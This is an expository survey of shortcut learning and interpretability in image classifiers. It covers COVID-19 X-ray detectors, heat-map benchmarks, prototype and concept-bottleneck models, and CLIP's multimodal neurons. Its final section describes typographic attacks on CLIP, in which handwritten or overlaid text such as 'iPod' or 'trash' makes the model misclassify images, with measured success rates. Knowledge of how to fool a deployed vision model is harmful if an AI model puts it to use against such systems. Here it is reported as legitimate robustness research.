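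Training and using a classifier at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they went through the images by hand.

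### COVID-19 detectors trained on two sources

In 2020 many research groups built networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Several took their positive images from one source and their negative images from another, so a network could use any systematic difference between the sources to predict the label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) rebuilt and audited detectors of this kind in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*.

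Their first dataset combined 112,120 negative X-rays from the NIH with 408 positive ones, which came from figures in publications and from websites. The second looked safer, with 96,270 negative X-rays from a hospital in Valencia, Spain, and 1,596 positive ones from hospitals in the same region. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, a dissertation that includes the study, gives these AUROC figures:

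| Trained on | New images from the same dataset | Images from the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| First dataset | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Second dataset | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Guessing gives 0.5, so the first detector lost about half of its advantage over guessing. Simpler networks and networks designed for COVID-19 showed the same drop. The original detectors still showed this drop when the researchers counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

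The outside test revealed a problem but not its cause, so DeGrave and colleagues made heat maps with Expected Gradients. This method averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, in this case real X-rays without COVID-19. Some maps marked the lungs, while others marked the letters or tokens that indicate left and right, the corners of the image, the diaphragm, or arrows drawn for publication.

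They tested the effect of the side markers by swapping them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The detector's output was in log odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of COVID-19 to the probability of no COVID-19. Swapping in the positive image's marker raised the negative X-ray's output from −13.86 to −0.01, or from about one chance in a million to almost 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. The positive X-ray's output fell from 10.00 to 4.37 after the marker swap, which is still a probability of nearly 99%, so the image clearly contained other evidence, medical or not.

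To remove the markers, the researchers cropped every X-ray to its central 75% and retrained the detectors, but performance on outside images did not improve. DeGrave's explanation is that the images contained many redundant shortcuts, so a network that lost one could use another.

Better data helped more. A third dataset took positive and negative X-rays from the same hospitals over the same period. Although it had about a twentieth as many images as the second, detectors trained on it scored 0.80 on the first dataset, compared with 0.70 for those trained on the second. They scored 0.79 on new images from their own hospitals, so the in-house test no longer overstated their performance. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative X-rays.

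### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image can show whether a classifier responded to the whiteness, size or texture of the lungs, which a heat map that is bright over the lungs does not reveal. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging* defines a counterfactual as an artificial image with minimal, realistic and meaningful changes that make a classifier switch to a chosen class. Comparing it with the original shows what changed. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, argue that seeing such changes matters particularly in medicine, where the relevant information often lies in texture and structure.

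DeGrave and colleagues made such images with CycleGAN, a method that learns to translate between two collections of pictures. One network, *G*, turns a negative X-ray *x* into one that looks positive, and another, *F*, turns a positive X-ray *y* into one that looks negative. Two further networks, the discriminators, learn to tell real X-rays from altered ones, while *G* and *F* learn to fool them. This alone would allow *G* to replace the patient with somebody else entirely. The training therefore also penalises

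L_cyc = E|F(G(x)) − x| + E|G(F(y)) − y|,

where E is the average over the training images. The penalty is small only if translating an X-ray to the other class and back returns roughly the same picture, which encourages *G* and *F* to preserve the patient's anatomy.

The networks made the lungs whiter when changing an X-ray from negative to positive and darker when doing the reverse, consistent with how radiologists recognise the disease. They also added or removed side markers and changed the brightness of the image borders. The detectors usually gave an altered X-ray the opposite label, so the changes included most of what the detectors relied on.

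CycleGAN doesn't use the detector, however, so it learns whatever distinguishes the two collections, including differences that may not affect the detector. When several things change at once, the new label also doesn't show which of them mattered, so the marker swaps were necessary.

### Five skin-lesion classifiers

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues dealt with the first of these weaknesses in *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023), which audits five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes, including two in smartphone apps. Heat maps work poorly for this task because a lesion's colours, pigment pattern and texture all occupy the same place, so marking the lesion does not separate them.

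The researchers trained a generative model against each classifier to alter images in ways that changed the classifier's output. They modified the method to discourage alterations that had no effect on the output. For each photograph, the model produced a "benign" and a "malignant" version. Comparing these versions with each other, instead of with the original, guards against mistaking a general side effect of the generator for a feature the classifier uses. Two dermatologists examined thousands of images without knowing which version was which, and recorded the differences.

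Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier, and it nearly always made the output more malignant, as it would a dermatologist's judgement. Some classifiers also responded to irregular pigment networks or a blue-white veil, which are recognised warning signs. The surrounding skin also affected the outputs. A pinker image made the output of one classifier, DeepDerm, more benign and that of Scanoma, a smartphone app, more malignant. DeGrave reports that the researchers tested this directly by shifting the colour of 20,260 photographs with a formula, and the outputs moved in the directions the counterfactuals had suggested. A change of lighting or camera could therefore alter the result.

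How often a difference appears in the counterfactuals is only a rough guide to its importance. The count also depends on how many photographs have the feature, how easily the generator can draw it and how readily a dermatologist notices it. The researchers further limited the sample by discarding images that had visible artefacts or didn't change the label. The method is better at identifying a cue and the direction of its effect on the classifier's output than at measuring the size of that effect.

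### Heat maps against radiologists

Doctors often use heat maps to check that a classifier has responded to the right part of an image. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, tested how well seven heat-map methods show this. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on a set of chest X-rays, and a separate group did the same independently to provide a human benchmark.

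One measure was overlap, the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. If a heat map and a radiologist each mark 100 pixels and have 50 in common, the overlap is 50/150, or 0.33. The other was hit rate, how often the map's brightest point falls inside the radiologist's outline. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but on average it did 26.6% worse than the human benchmark on overlap and 29.4% worse on hit rate.

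The average combines very different results. For lung lesions, which are often small, Grad-CAM's overlap was 76.2% worse than the radiologists'. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, it was 56.1% better. The networks were very good at detecting tubes, pacemakers and other devices, with an AUROC of 0.969, but the heatmap's brightest point was on the device only 35.7% of the time.

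Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the error comes from the heat map or the classifier, the same difficulty as with the brain tumour maps. In either case, a doctor should not assume that the bright area shows where the disease is.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

The COVID-19 researchers already suspected a shortcut when they made their heat maps, but a hospital engineer who receives a finished classifier may not. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations would help in that situation.

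The researchers planted one of three signals in the training images for a single class: a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background. The images were X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. To test a network, they added the signal to images that it had put in other classes. They counted the network as flawed if it then put more than 85% of those images in the class associated with the signal. In a sound network, the figure was below 10%.

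The table shows results for a tag on hand X-rays. The numbers are SSIM scores, the measure of visual similarity used in the randomisation tests. An ideal map here marks only the tag.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed network, tag present: similarity to the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound network, tag present: similarity to the same map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
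| Flawed and sound networks compared, no tag present | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps mark the tag when the network relies on it (first row), but they also mark it, only somewhat less, when the network ignores it (second row). The watermark experiment on cats and dogs found the same kind of false alarm. The maps were unreliable for the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

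The third row represents an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and examines ordinary X-rays without one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not reveal the flaw. That conclusion is questionable because, by their own rule of thumb, scores between 0.2 and 0.4 mean that the maps are only weakly similar. Except with guided backpropagation, the flawed network's maps did look different from a sound network's. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. However, an engineer usually has no sound network to compare with, and a map of an X-ray without a tag cannot point to the tag.

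Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a machine learning model. Those who saw no explanations gave the flawed classifier a median of 4. Those who saw any of three kinds of explanation, but had no warning about shortcuts, gave it a median of 3. Explanations made people less enthusiastic, but not enough to reject the classifier. The only group with a median below 3 had received a warning and used TCAV, which measures how strongly a network responds to a concept the user names.

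### Testing at another hospital instead

These results support a simpler policy of ignoring explanations and testing the classifier on patients from other hospitals. This measures what doctors and patients care about, requires no theory of how the network works and can expose shortcuts nobody has thought of. Zech and colleagues call heat maps inexact and recommend testing at a variety of hospitals under real conditions. But DeGrave reports that some medical AI devices approved in the United States appear to have been tested only internally.

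DeGrave and colleagues reply that some shortcuts work at the other hospital too. In both of their datasets, a larger share of men than women had COVID-19, and networks can recognise a patient's sex from chest X-rays taken at hospitals outside their training data. Patient positioning also differed between positive and negative images in the same way in both datasets. Part of the 0.76 on outside images may therefore have come from shortcuts. They conclude that explanations should be required before clinical use.

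Zech and colleagues describe how a classifier could pass a test on X-rays from other hospitals and still be dangerous. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. It might do well at every hospital that treats patients this way but miss the untreated patients in an emergency department, who need the diagnosis most.

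A better-chosen external test, using patients without tubes, would expose the fault without any need for an explanation, but somebody first has to suspect that the tubes matter. A heat map or a counterfactual image may prompt that idea, or it may not. Several groups that built COVID-19 detectors published between one and three heat maps each and reported no shortcuts. DeGrave recommends examining maps across a whole sample of patients, but admits that doing this rigorously takes a lot of work.

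A drop in a classifier's score at an outside hospital is also hard to interpret without further investigation. The new hospital may have sicker patients or define the disease differently, and either difference can change the score even if the classifier uses no shortcut.

Explanations are too unreliable to be a prerequisite for approval, because heat maps often mark a tag that does not affect the network's output. Unremarkable heat maps are no reason to approve a classifier that has not passed external tests. Explanations are more useful for deciding which subgroups to test and which image edits to try, especially after a classifier has done suspiciously well or unexpectedly badly.

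### Shortcuts in more recent work

Shortcuts are still a practical problem in medical imaging. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites shortcuts as a major reason why a review conducted a year into the pandemic found few clinically viable models, and warns that adding data does not necessarily help. Bender and colleagues showed in tests on tissue slides that large pretrained models have not eliminated the problem either.

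A classifier's performance can fall even within one institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) trained a COVID-19 classifier that reached an AUROC of 0.76 on its original set of patients but only 0.67 on a second set from the same institution that covered a longer period. The drop alone does not show that a shortcut caused it.

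Some researchers now look for shortcuts in the data before anyone trains a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each respond to one kind of irrelevant difference, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate the positive X-rays from the negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The networks found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but found neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. This approach needs no heat maps, but each network detects only the kind of shortcut it was built for.

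Counterfactual images have spread to other specialties, with newer generators called diffusion models. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) applies such images to classifiers of tissue images.

Researchers now also take precautions against known shortcuts in routine testing. For *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification*, researchers blanked out a 48-pixel border on the external test images to remove any side markers. This rules out one shortcut, but in the COVID-19 study, cropping the edges made no difference to performance at other hospitals.

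## Bird species and mammograms: classifiers built to show their reasons

If heat maps cannot be relied on to expose shortcuts, a hospital could instead ask for a classifier whose calculation people can read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that high-stakes decisions call for such interpretable models and that post hoc explanations are a poor substitute.

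### The case against explaining black boxes

Rudin begins by arguing that if a simple model meant to explain a black box matched it perfectly, people could use the simple model instead. But an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong one time in ten, and users who can't tell when it is wrong have no good reason to trust it or the black box.

Even if a simple model matched a program's outputs perfectly, it might use different information to reach them. Rudin's example is a program that predicts whether someone will be arrested again. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a simple model could imitate the program fairly well by using race, even if the program does not. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made the mistake of inferring from such a model that COMPAS, a commercial risk score widely used in US courts, depends on race.

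Heat maps also leave out too much. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog for which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. The maps show where the evidence is in the image, but not why it should count for a dog rather than a flute.

Rudin argues that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth, at least for data with meaningful features. On records from Broward County, Florida, three short rules about age, sex and past offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In a project on failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data. Being able to interpret the results and correct the data brought much larger gains.

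Rudin also suggests a general reason why accurate, simple models might exist. A finite dataset usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and Rudin calls this group of models a Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can understand. This is a conjecture, and it doesn't provide a way to find such a model. Rudin nevertheless proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law could forbid black boxes wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

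The dilemma is convincing against an explanation meant to imitate the whole black box. It is weaker against a narrower claim, such as "removing the copyright tag makes this classifier miss the horse", which can be true even though it could not replace the classifier. A developer can also check whether LIME's linear model matches the classifier on a given picture. Checking whether both depend on the same features is much harder, so the example about race is the more serious challenge.

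### What counts as simple in a photograph

Rudin's short, accurate models use tables with columns such as age and number of arrests, but a photograph has no such columns. A rule that used only five pixels would be short, but it would stop working as soon as the camera moved. Rudin accepts that sparsity makes no sense for pixels and that computer vision has no clear definition of interpretability.

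Simplicity also depends on the reader. A radiologist knows what a "spiculated margin" is, but most patients do not.

Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, shares Rudin's low opinion of post hoc methods but thinks many institutions can no longer choose between a black box and an interpretable model. Large language models have become part of their infrastructure, and nobody can replace one with a decision tree. Leonelli proposes using a Bayesian network, a map of probabilities that experts specify in advance, for the reasoning, and the language model only to translate between the network and ordinary text. That translation is still unsolved. Developers of a classifier for one type of medical image, by contrast, can still choose its design.

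For images, Rudin starts from how people explain such judgements to one another. A birdwatcher might point to a bird's head and wing bars and say they look like a clay-coloured sparrow's.

### ProtoPNet: this looks like that

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built this kind of comparison into a network called ProtoPNet, short for prototypical part network. Rudin was one of the researchers. They trained it on CUB, a standard collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. It classifies a photograph as follows:

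1. Convolutional layers turn the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 patches, each described by a list of 128 to 512 numbers.
2. The network compares every patch with 2,000 prototypes, ten for each species. A prototype is the list of numbers for one patch of a training photograph, so a program can display it as a picture, such as the head of a particular woodpecker.
3. For each prototype, the network keeps the similarity score of the patch that matches best.
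4. For each species, it multiplies the similarity scores by weights and adds them up. Softmax turns the totals into probabilities.

If *d* is the squared distance between the numbers for a patch and those for a prototype, the similarity is

s = log[ (d + 1) / (d + ε) ],

where ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite when the match is perfect. With ε = 0.0001, distances of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 give similarities of 9.21, 4.61, 2.40 and 0.69.

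In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker has a similarity of 6.499 to a prototype head of that species, and its wing has a similarity of 4.392 to a prototype wing. With weights of 1, these two matches would add 10.891 to the score for "red-bellied woodpecker". A reader can check the sum using the full list of matches. Unlike a LIME explanation, this list is part of the calculation that produced the label.

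Training has three stages, which can be repeated. The first adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes so that each photograph has a patch close to a prototype of its own species and no patch close to another species' prototype. The second replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species. The third refits the final weights and pushes those linking a species to other species' prototypes towards zero. This discourages explanations such as "it must be this species because it lacks a feature of that one".

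Chen and colleagues added their prototype layer to six standard networks and compared each network with and without the layer. The figures are percentage accuracies on photographs cropped around the bird.

| Underlying network | With prototypes | Ordinary version |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1 | 74.6 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0 | 75.1 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2 | 82.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0 | 81.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2 | 80.5 |
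| DenseNet-161 | 80.1 | 82.2 |

Prototypes improved the accuracy of the two weakest networks and reduced that of the other four by up to 3.5 percentage points. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the best ordinary networks of the time. However, the combined explanation can draw on up to 6,000 prototypes, which makes it less simple. On uncropped photographs, a combination of three reached 80.8%, while the best competing network reached 86.5%.

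### Prototypes for breast masses

*IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to mammograms. It classifies the edge of a breast mass as circumscribed (sharply defined), indistinct, or spiculated (with spikes radiating outwards). A spiculated edge is a warning sign of cancer.

The researchers first tried ProtoPNet without changes. It was highly accurate on validation images but relied on parts of the image unrelated to the mass. A classifier that shows its reasons can learn shortcuts like any other. Rudin had written that an interpretable model would have made the shortcut in the pneumonia study impossible to miss. Here the prototypes helped expose the problem, but somebody had to know which parts of a mammogram should matter.

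To correct it, a radiologist marked the relevant part of the edge on 30 images, and training then penalised prototypes that responded anywhere else. The researchers also averaged the nine best-matching patches out of 196, where ProtoPNet uses only the best one. The resulting classifier, IAIA-BL, estimates the probability of cancer from the three edge scores alone. It calculates

y = −16 · circumscribed − 10 · indistinct + 6 · spiculated,

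and the probability is σ((y − 155)/100), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

| Measure | IAIA-BL | Plain ProtoPNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for type of edge | 0.951 | 0.911 | 0.947 |
| AUROC for cancer | 0.84 | not given | 0.87 |
| Share of the most highlighted area that lies on the mass | 94% | 51% | 45% |

Radiologists estimating the probability of cancer reached an AUROC of 0.91. They had more information than the classifier but worked on ordinary consumer monitors.

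The edge results support Rudin's claim about accuracy, though the test set had only 78 images and the margins of error are wide. Barnett and colleagues gave the black box an advantage by picking the version of VGG-16 that did best on the test images. However, they left out 620 of their 1,136 images, mostly because the edge of the mass was obscured, and a clinic could not leave out those patients.

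The last row of the table needs more caution. Barnett and colleagues had trained IAIA-BL, but not VGG-16, to highlight the mass. The VGG-16 figure also comes from Grad-CAM, so part of the gap may reflect the heat-map method rather than the network.

### When a match is hard to see

ProtoPNet's final sum is easy to follow, but the convolutional layers that convert image patches into numbers are as opaque as those of any other network. Two patches match if their numbers are close, and a person looking at them has to guess what they have in common. A woodpecker's head might match a prototype because of its red colour, the shape of its beak or the blurred leaves behind it. Sometimes people may see no resemblance.

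In *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) respond by explaining the prototypes. Their method estimates how much visual properties such as colour and texture matter to a prototype. This information is useful, but it comes from a separate procedure applied after training, which Rudin wanted to avoid by using interpretable models.

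The location of a match can also mislead. ProtoPNet enlarges its coarse grid to the size of the photograph and draws a box around the strongest match. But each convolution mixes information from neighbouring positions, so after many layers the numbers for one patch can depend on pixels well outside the box.

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) introduces the Hindered Transformer, a network designed to limit this mixing. An ordinary vision transformer passes information back and forth between patches. The Hindered Transformer processes them separately and adds their contributions to a summary, so the score for a class is a sum over patches. Its later layers merge neighbouring patches, which makes the map of contributions coarser. The network loses some accuracy, which the researchers describe as a reasonable trade-off. The sum shows how much each patch contributed,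 but not whether its colour or its shape was responsible.

### From image to concepts to class

Concept bottleneck models avoid some of this guesswork by using named properties. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks in two parts. The first part, *g*, scores a list of concepts in the picture *x*, and the second, *f*, predicts the class from those scores alone, so the model computes *f*(*g*(*x*)). They used 112 concepts for the birds in CUB, such as wing colour and beak shape, and ten for X-rays of knees with arthritis, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space.

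A user can correct a concept and see what happens to the prediction. Suppose a model decides whether a bird is a certain kind of woodpecker from two concepts, "red crown" and "barred back". Their scores are 0.9 and 0.2, their weights are 2 and 3, and the bias is −1.5. The total is

2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.2 − 1.5 = 0.9,

and the logistic function turns 0.9 into a probability of 0.71. An expert sees that the back is clearly barred and changes the second score to 1. The total becomes 1.8 + 3 − 1.5 = 3.3 and the probability rises to 0.96. Changing the score to 0 instead would give 0.57, so the prediction depends heavily on this concept.

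Koh and colleagues trained their models in three ways. Independent training fits *f* to the true concept labels, while sequential training fits it to the concept scores that *g* has already learned to produce. Joint training fits both parts at once and minimises

error in the class + λ × error in the concepts,

where a small λ gives priority to the class. The knee figures below are typical errors on a scale of severity from 0 to 3.

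| Model | Error in knee severity | Bird species wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On the knee task, the concept models were slightly more accurate than the ordinary network, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match it. On the bird task, the concept models were between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points less accurate. A likely reason for the difference is that radiologists use these same ten concepts to grade a knee, so the concepts contain most of what the grade depends on, whereas a list of 112 attributes may leave out details that distinguish similar birds. Whether using concepts reduces accuracy therefore depends on the task, particularly on whether people already have the right concepts for it.

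Concepts can also protect against shortcuts. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then swapped the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48.2% for the joint model. A given wing colour or beak shape appears in many species and so against many backgrounds, which makes the background less useful for predicting it. Koh and colleagues do not expect every set of concepts to help this way.

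Replacing just two of the ten knee concepts with their true values also reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But for a joint model with a very small λ, using true values slightly increased the error, because the model's concept scores no longer matched their names closely enough for corrections to help.

### Concept scores with hidden information

A concept score can carry information about more than the concept it is named after, a problem called leakage. Suppose a network gives "black wings" a score of 0.90 for every crow and 0.95 for every raven. Both scores indicate black wings, but the final layer can use the difference to tell the birds apart. The explanation would list black wings as a reason, although the decision depended on whatever made the scores differ.

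*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) traces the problem to training, which requires each internal number to predict its concept but doesn't stop the number from carrying other information. The paper proposes a minimal concept bottleneck model, which also requires the concept to predict the number. Knowing only that a bird has black wings isn't enough to predict whether the score is 0.90 or 0.95, so this requirement pushes the two scores together.

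De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, tested for leakage in VLG-CBM, an earlier method that uses a language model to suggest concepts and an object detector to find them in pictures. When they replaced the concepts with random words, the method was still nearly as accurate on birds as an ordinary network, using only one or two "concepts" per prediction. VLG-CBM had searched for each concept only in pictures of the species it was supposed to describe, so learning the concept was almost the same as learning the species. When the researchers labelled every concept in all the pictures, accuracy fell sharply for both random words and real concepts.

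Letting only a few concepts influence each prediction can reduce leakage. De Santis and colleagues measure how many concepts have an influence with the number of contributing concepts (NCC). A concept's contribution is the size of its score multiplied by its weight, and the NCC is the average number of concepts needed to cover a chosen share of the total contribution, here 95%. If five concepts contribute 5, 3, 1, 0.6 and 0.4, the total is 10. The largest three cover only 9, so it takes four to reach 9.5.

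### Concepts taken from the network itself

De Santis and colleagues also developed a method called M-CBM, which MIT News described in *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* in March 2026. Earlier methods mostly used concepts that experts or language models suggested in advance, and these were not always usable. One list for skin lesions included "warm to the touch", which a photograph cannot show.

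M-CBM looks for concepts that a trained network already uses. A small network called a sparse autoencoder re-expresses the trained network's internal numbers using units, only a few of which are active at a time. GPT-4.1 then compares ten pictures that activate a unit strongly with ten that do not, and names the unit. For each concept, it also labels up to about 1,000 pictures by whether they show it. Finally, a new layer learns to predict these labels, and a linear classifier with few non-zero weights predicts the class from that layer's scores.

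The table gives accuracy in per cent with an NCC of five.

| Task | Ordinary network | M-CBM | Best earlier concept model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 76.7 | 73.7 | 69.1 |
| Skin lesions | 79.4 | 72.8 | 64.6 |
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 72.2 | 62.2 |

M-CBM clearly beats the earlier concept models but is still 3 to 7 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary networks. De Santis told MIT News that "black-box models that are not interpretable still outperform ours". The concept models have not reached the equal accuracy Rudin hoped for on these tasks, and for skin lesions the gap is large enough to matter.

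The method uses an average of five concepts for each prediction, not counting those responsible for the last 5% of the contributions. MIT News leaves out both qualifications when it says that the method uses only five. Limiting the number of concepts does not eliminate leakage. On the birds, real concepts did better than random words at an NCC of three to five, but the advantage had largely disappeared by ten. Even at low NCC values, random words did far better than guessing.

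M-CBM wrongly classified one skin lesion as basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, mainly because of a high score for "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that score's contribution to zero gave the correct diagnosis. A dermatologist shown this explanation could check whether the nests were really there.

The concept names are not fully reliable, because they are a language model's guesses about what activates a unit. Some concepts for ordinary moles referred to skin tone, probably because GPT-4.1 misinterpreted the highlighting the researchers had added to the pictures. De Santis and colleagues also acknowledge that the step from picture to concepts is still a black box, and that they have no systematic way to tell whether a concept depends on a shortcut.

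### Finding the concept in the picture

A network could predict "horns" from the field where cattle usually stand. *SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which concept scores did not depend on the matching parts of the picture. The paper's own model, also called SL-CBM, produces a map for each concept and combines these maps with a summary of the whole picture to calculate the concept scores. It makes a map for a class by adding up the concept maps using the classifier's weights.

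Zhang and colleagues tested it on RIVAL-10, a set of images in ten classes with outlines of 18 visual attributes. They compared it with CSS, an earlier concept model, and used Grad-CAM to make the maps for CSS.

| Measure | SL-CBM | CSS |
|---|---|---|
| Class accuracy | 99.1% | 98.7% |
| Concept accuracy | 90.2% | 85.7% |
| Share of the marked area that lies on the concept | 44.6% | 39.3% |
| Overlap between the marked area and the concept | 16.2% | 17.1% |

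SL-CBM predicts the concepts better, and more of the area it marks lies on them. But more than half of the marked area is still in the wrong place, and SL-CBM scores slightly lower than CSS on the usual measure of overlap. Its class map also doesn't show exactly how the classifier reaches its result, since the classifier uses the combined concept scores rather than the maps alone. On the CUB birds, SL-CBM identified 60.9% of the species correctly, compared with 58.9% for the better of two earlier concept models.

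### Whether people can use the reasons

These accuracy figures don't show whether people make better decisions when they can read a classifier's reasons. In Koh and colleagues' experiments, the "expert" who corrected the concepts was a program that looked up the recorded labels. For the birds, the researchers assumed that all members of a species share the same attributes and that nobody ever misidentifies one. They say careful human studies would be needed to show that a radiologist and a model do better together than either does alone.

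Barnett and colleagues did not test whether IAIA-BL helps radiologists either. They argue that a classifier's reasons matter in mammography because doctors recommend a biopsy whenever the risk of cancer is above 2%. A probability alone rarely changes the recommendation, since it is the same at 5% as at 95%. A doctor who can see that the classifier matched the wrong part of the image at least has grounds to overrule it.

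Doctors may not notice, however, because people can rely too heavily on transparent models. A convincing pair of matching pictures or a short list of medical terms could encourage this overreliance. Researchers have since tested a melanoma system, built on a concept bottleneck, with dermatologists. For mammograms, Barnett and colleagues suggest comparing breast specialists with radiologists who read them only occasionally, because less experienced readers have gained more from other AI systems.

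## CLIP: concepts inside a large vision model

Designers build named concepts into a concept bottleneck model, but researchers also look for concepts in networks that weren't designed to contain them. They have often studied CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a vision model that OpenAI announced in 2021. CLIP learned from captions instead of class labels, and developers build many other systems on it. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) describes CLIP as arguably the default choice for the part of a multimodal language model that processes images.

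### Matching pictures with captions

To train CLIP, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the internet, as they describe in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers *u*, and a text encoder turns a text into a list *v* of the same length. Their cosine similarity measures how nearly the two lists point in the same direction:

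sim(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|).

Each training step takes *N* pictures and their *N* texts, raises the similarity of the *N* matching pairs and lowers that of the *N*² − *N* mismatched pairs. CLIP's training used an *N* of 32,768, so each step involved more than a billion mismatched pairs.

Anyone can use CLIP as a classifier by writing a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". CLIP picks the caption most similar to the picture. To turn these similarities into probabilities, it multiplies them by a scale factor of up to 100 and applies softmax. If "dog" has a similarity of 0.30 and "cat" has 0.27, a factor of 100 turns these into 30 and 27, and softmax gives "dog" a probability of 95%. A high probability therefore means only that one caption fits better than the others. Used this way, CLIP matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on ImageNet without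 training on any of its 1.28 million labelled pictures.

### A unit that responds to Spider-Man

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined individual units of CLIP's image encoder. One unit responds to photographs of Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of him and images of the written word "spider". By contrast, a face unit in Inception v1, an older network, responds to photographs of faces but not much to drawings or text. Other CLIP units respond to regions of the world, emotions or colours. The unit for yellow also responds to the written words "banana" and "lemon".

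*Multimodal neurons*, OpenAI's summary of this research, describes two tools for finding out what a unit responds to. Feature visualisation creates a picture that strongly activates the unit by repeatedly adjusting pixels, the same method Simonyan and colleagues used for whole classes. The other tool searches a large collection of real pictures for those that activate the unit most.

With these tools, Goh and colleagues judged 76% of 50 sampled units interpretable. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, and they could not interpret the remaining 6%.

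A unit's strongest responses show only part of what it does. Goh and colleagues labelled about 650 pictures from across the full range of activations of a unit that responds to Donald Trump. More than 90% of the pictures with extremely high activations related to Trump, but the unit also responded, more weakly, to Mike Pence. Neither tool shows what the rest of the network does with a unit's output.

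### The apple labelled "iPod"

CLIP classified an apple as an iPod when researchers stuck a handwritten note saying "iPod" on it, The Decoder reports in *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*. According to Gizmodo Australia, CLIP was also more confident in its answer with the note than without it. Goh and colleagues call this a typographic attack. They tested such attacks by writing a text eight times across each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and counting how often the classifier switched to the intended wrong class.

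| Text added | Intended wrong class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| Three dollar signs | Piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

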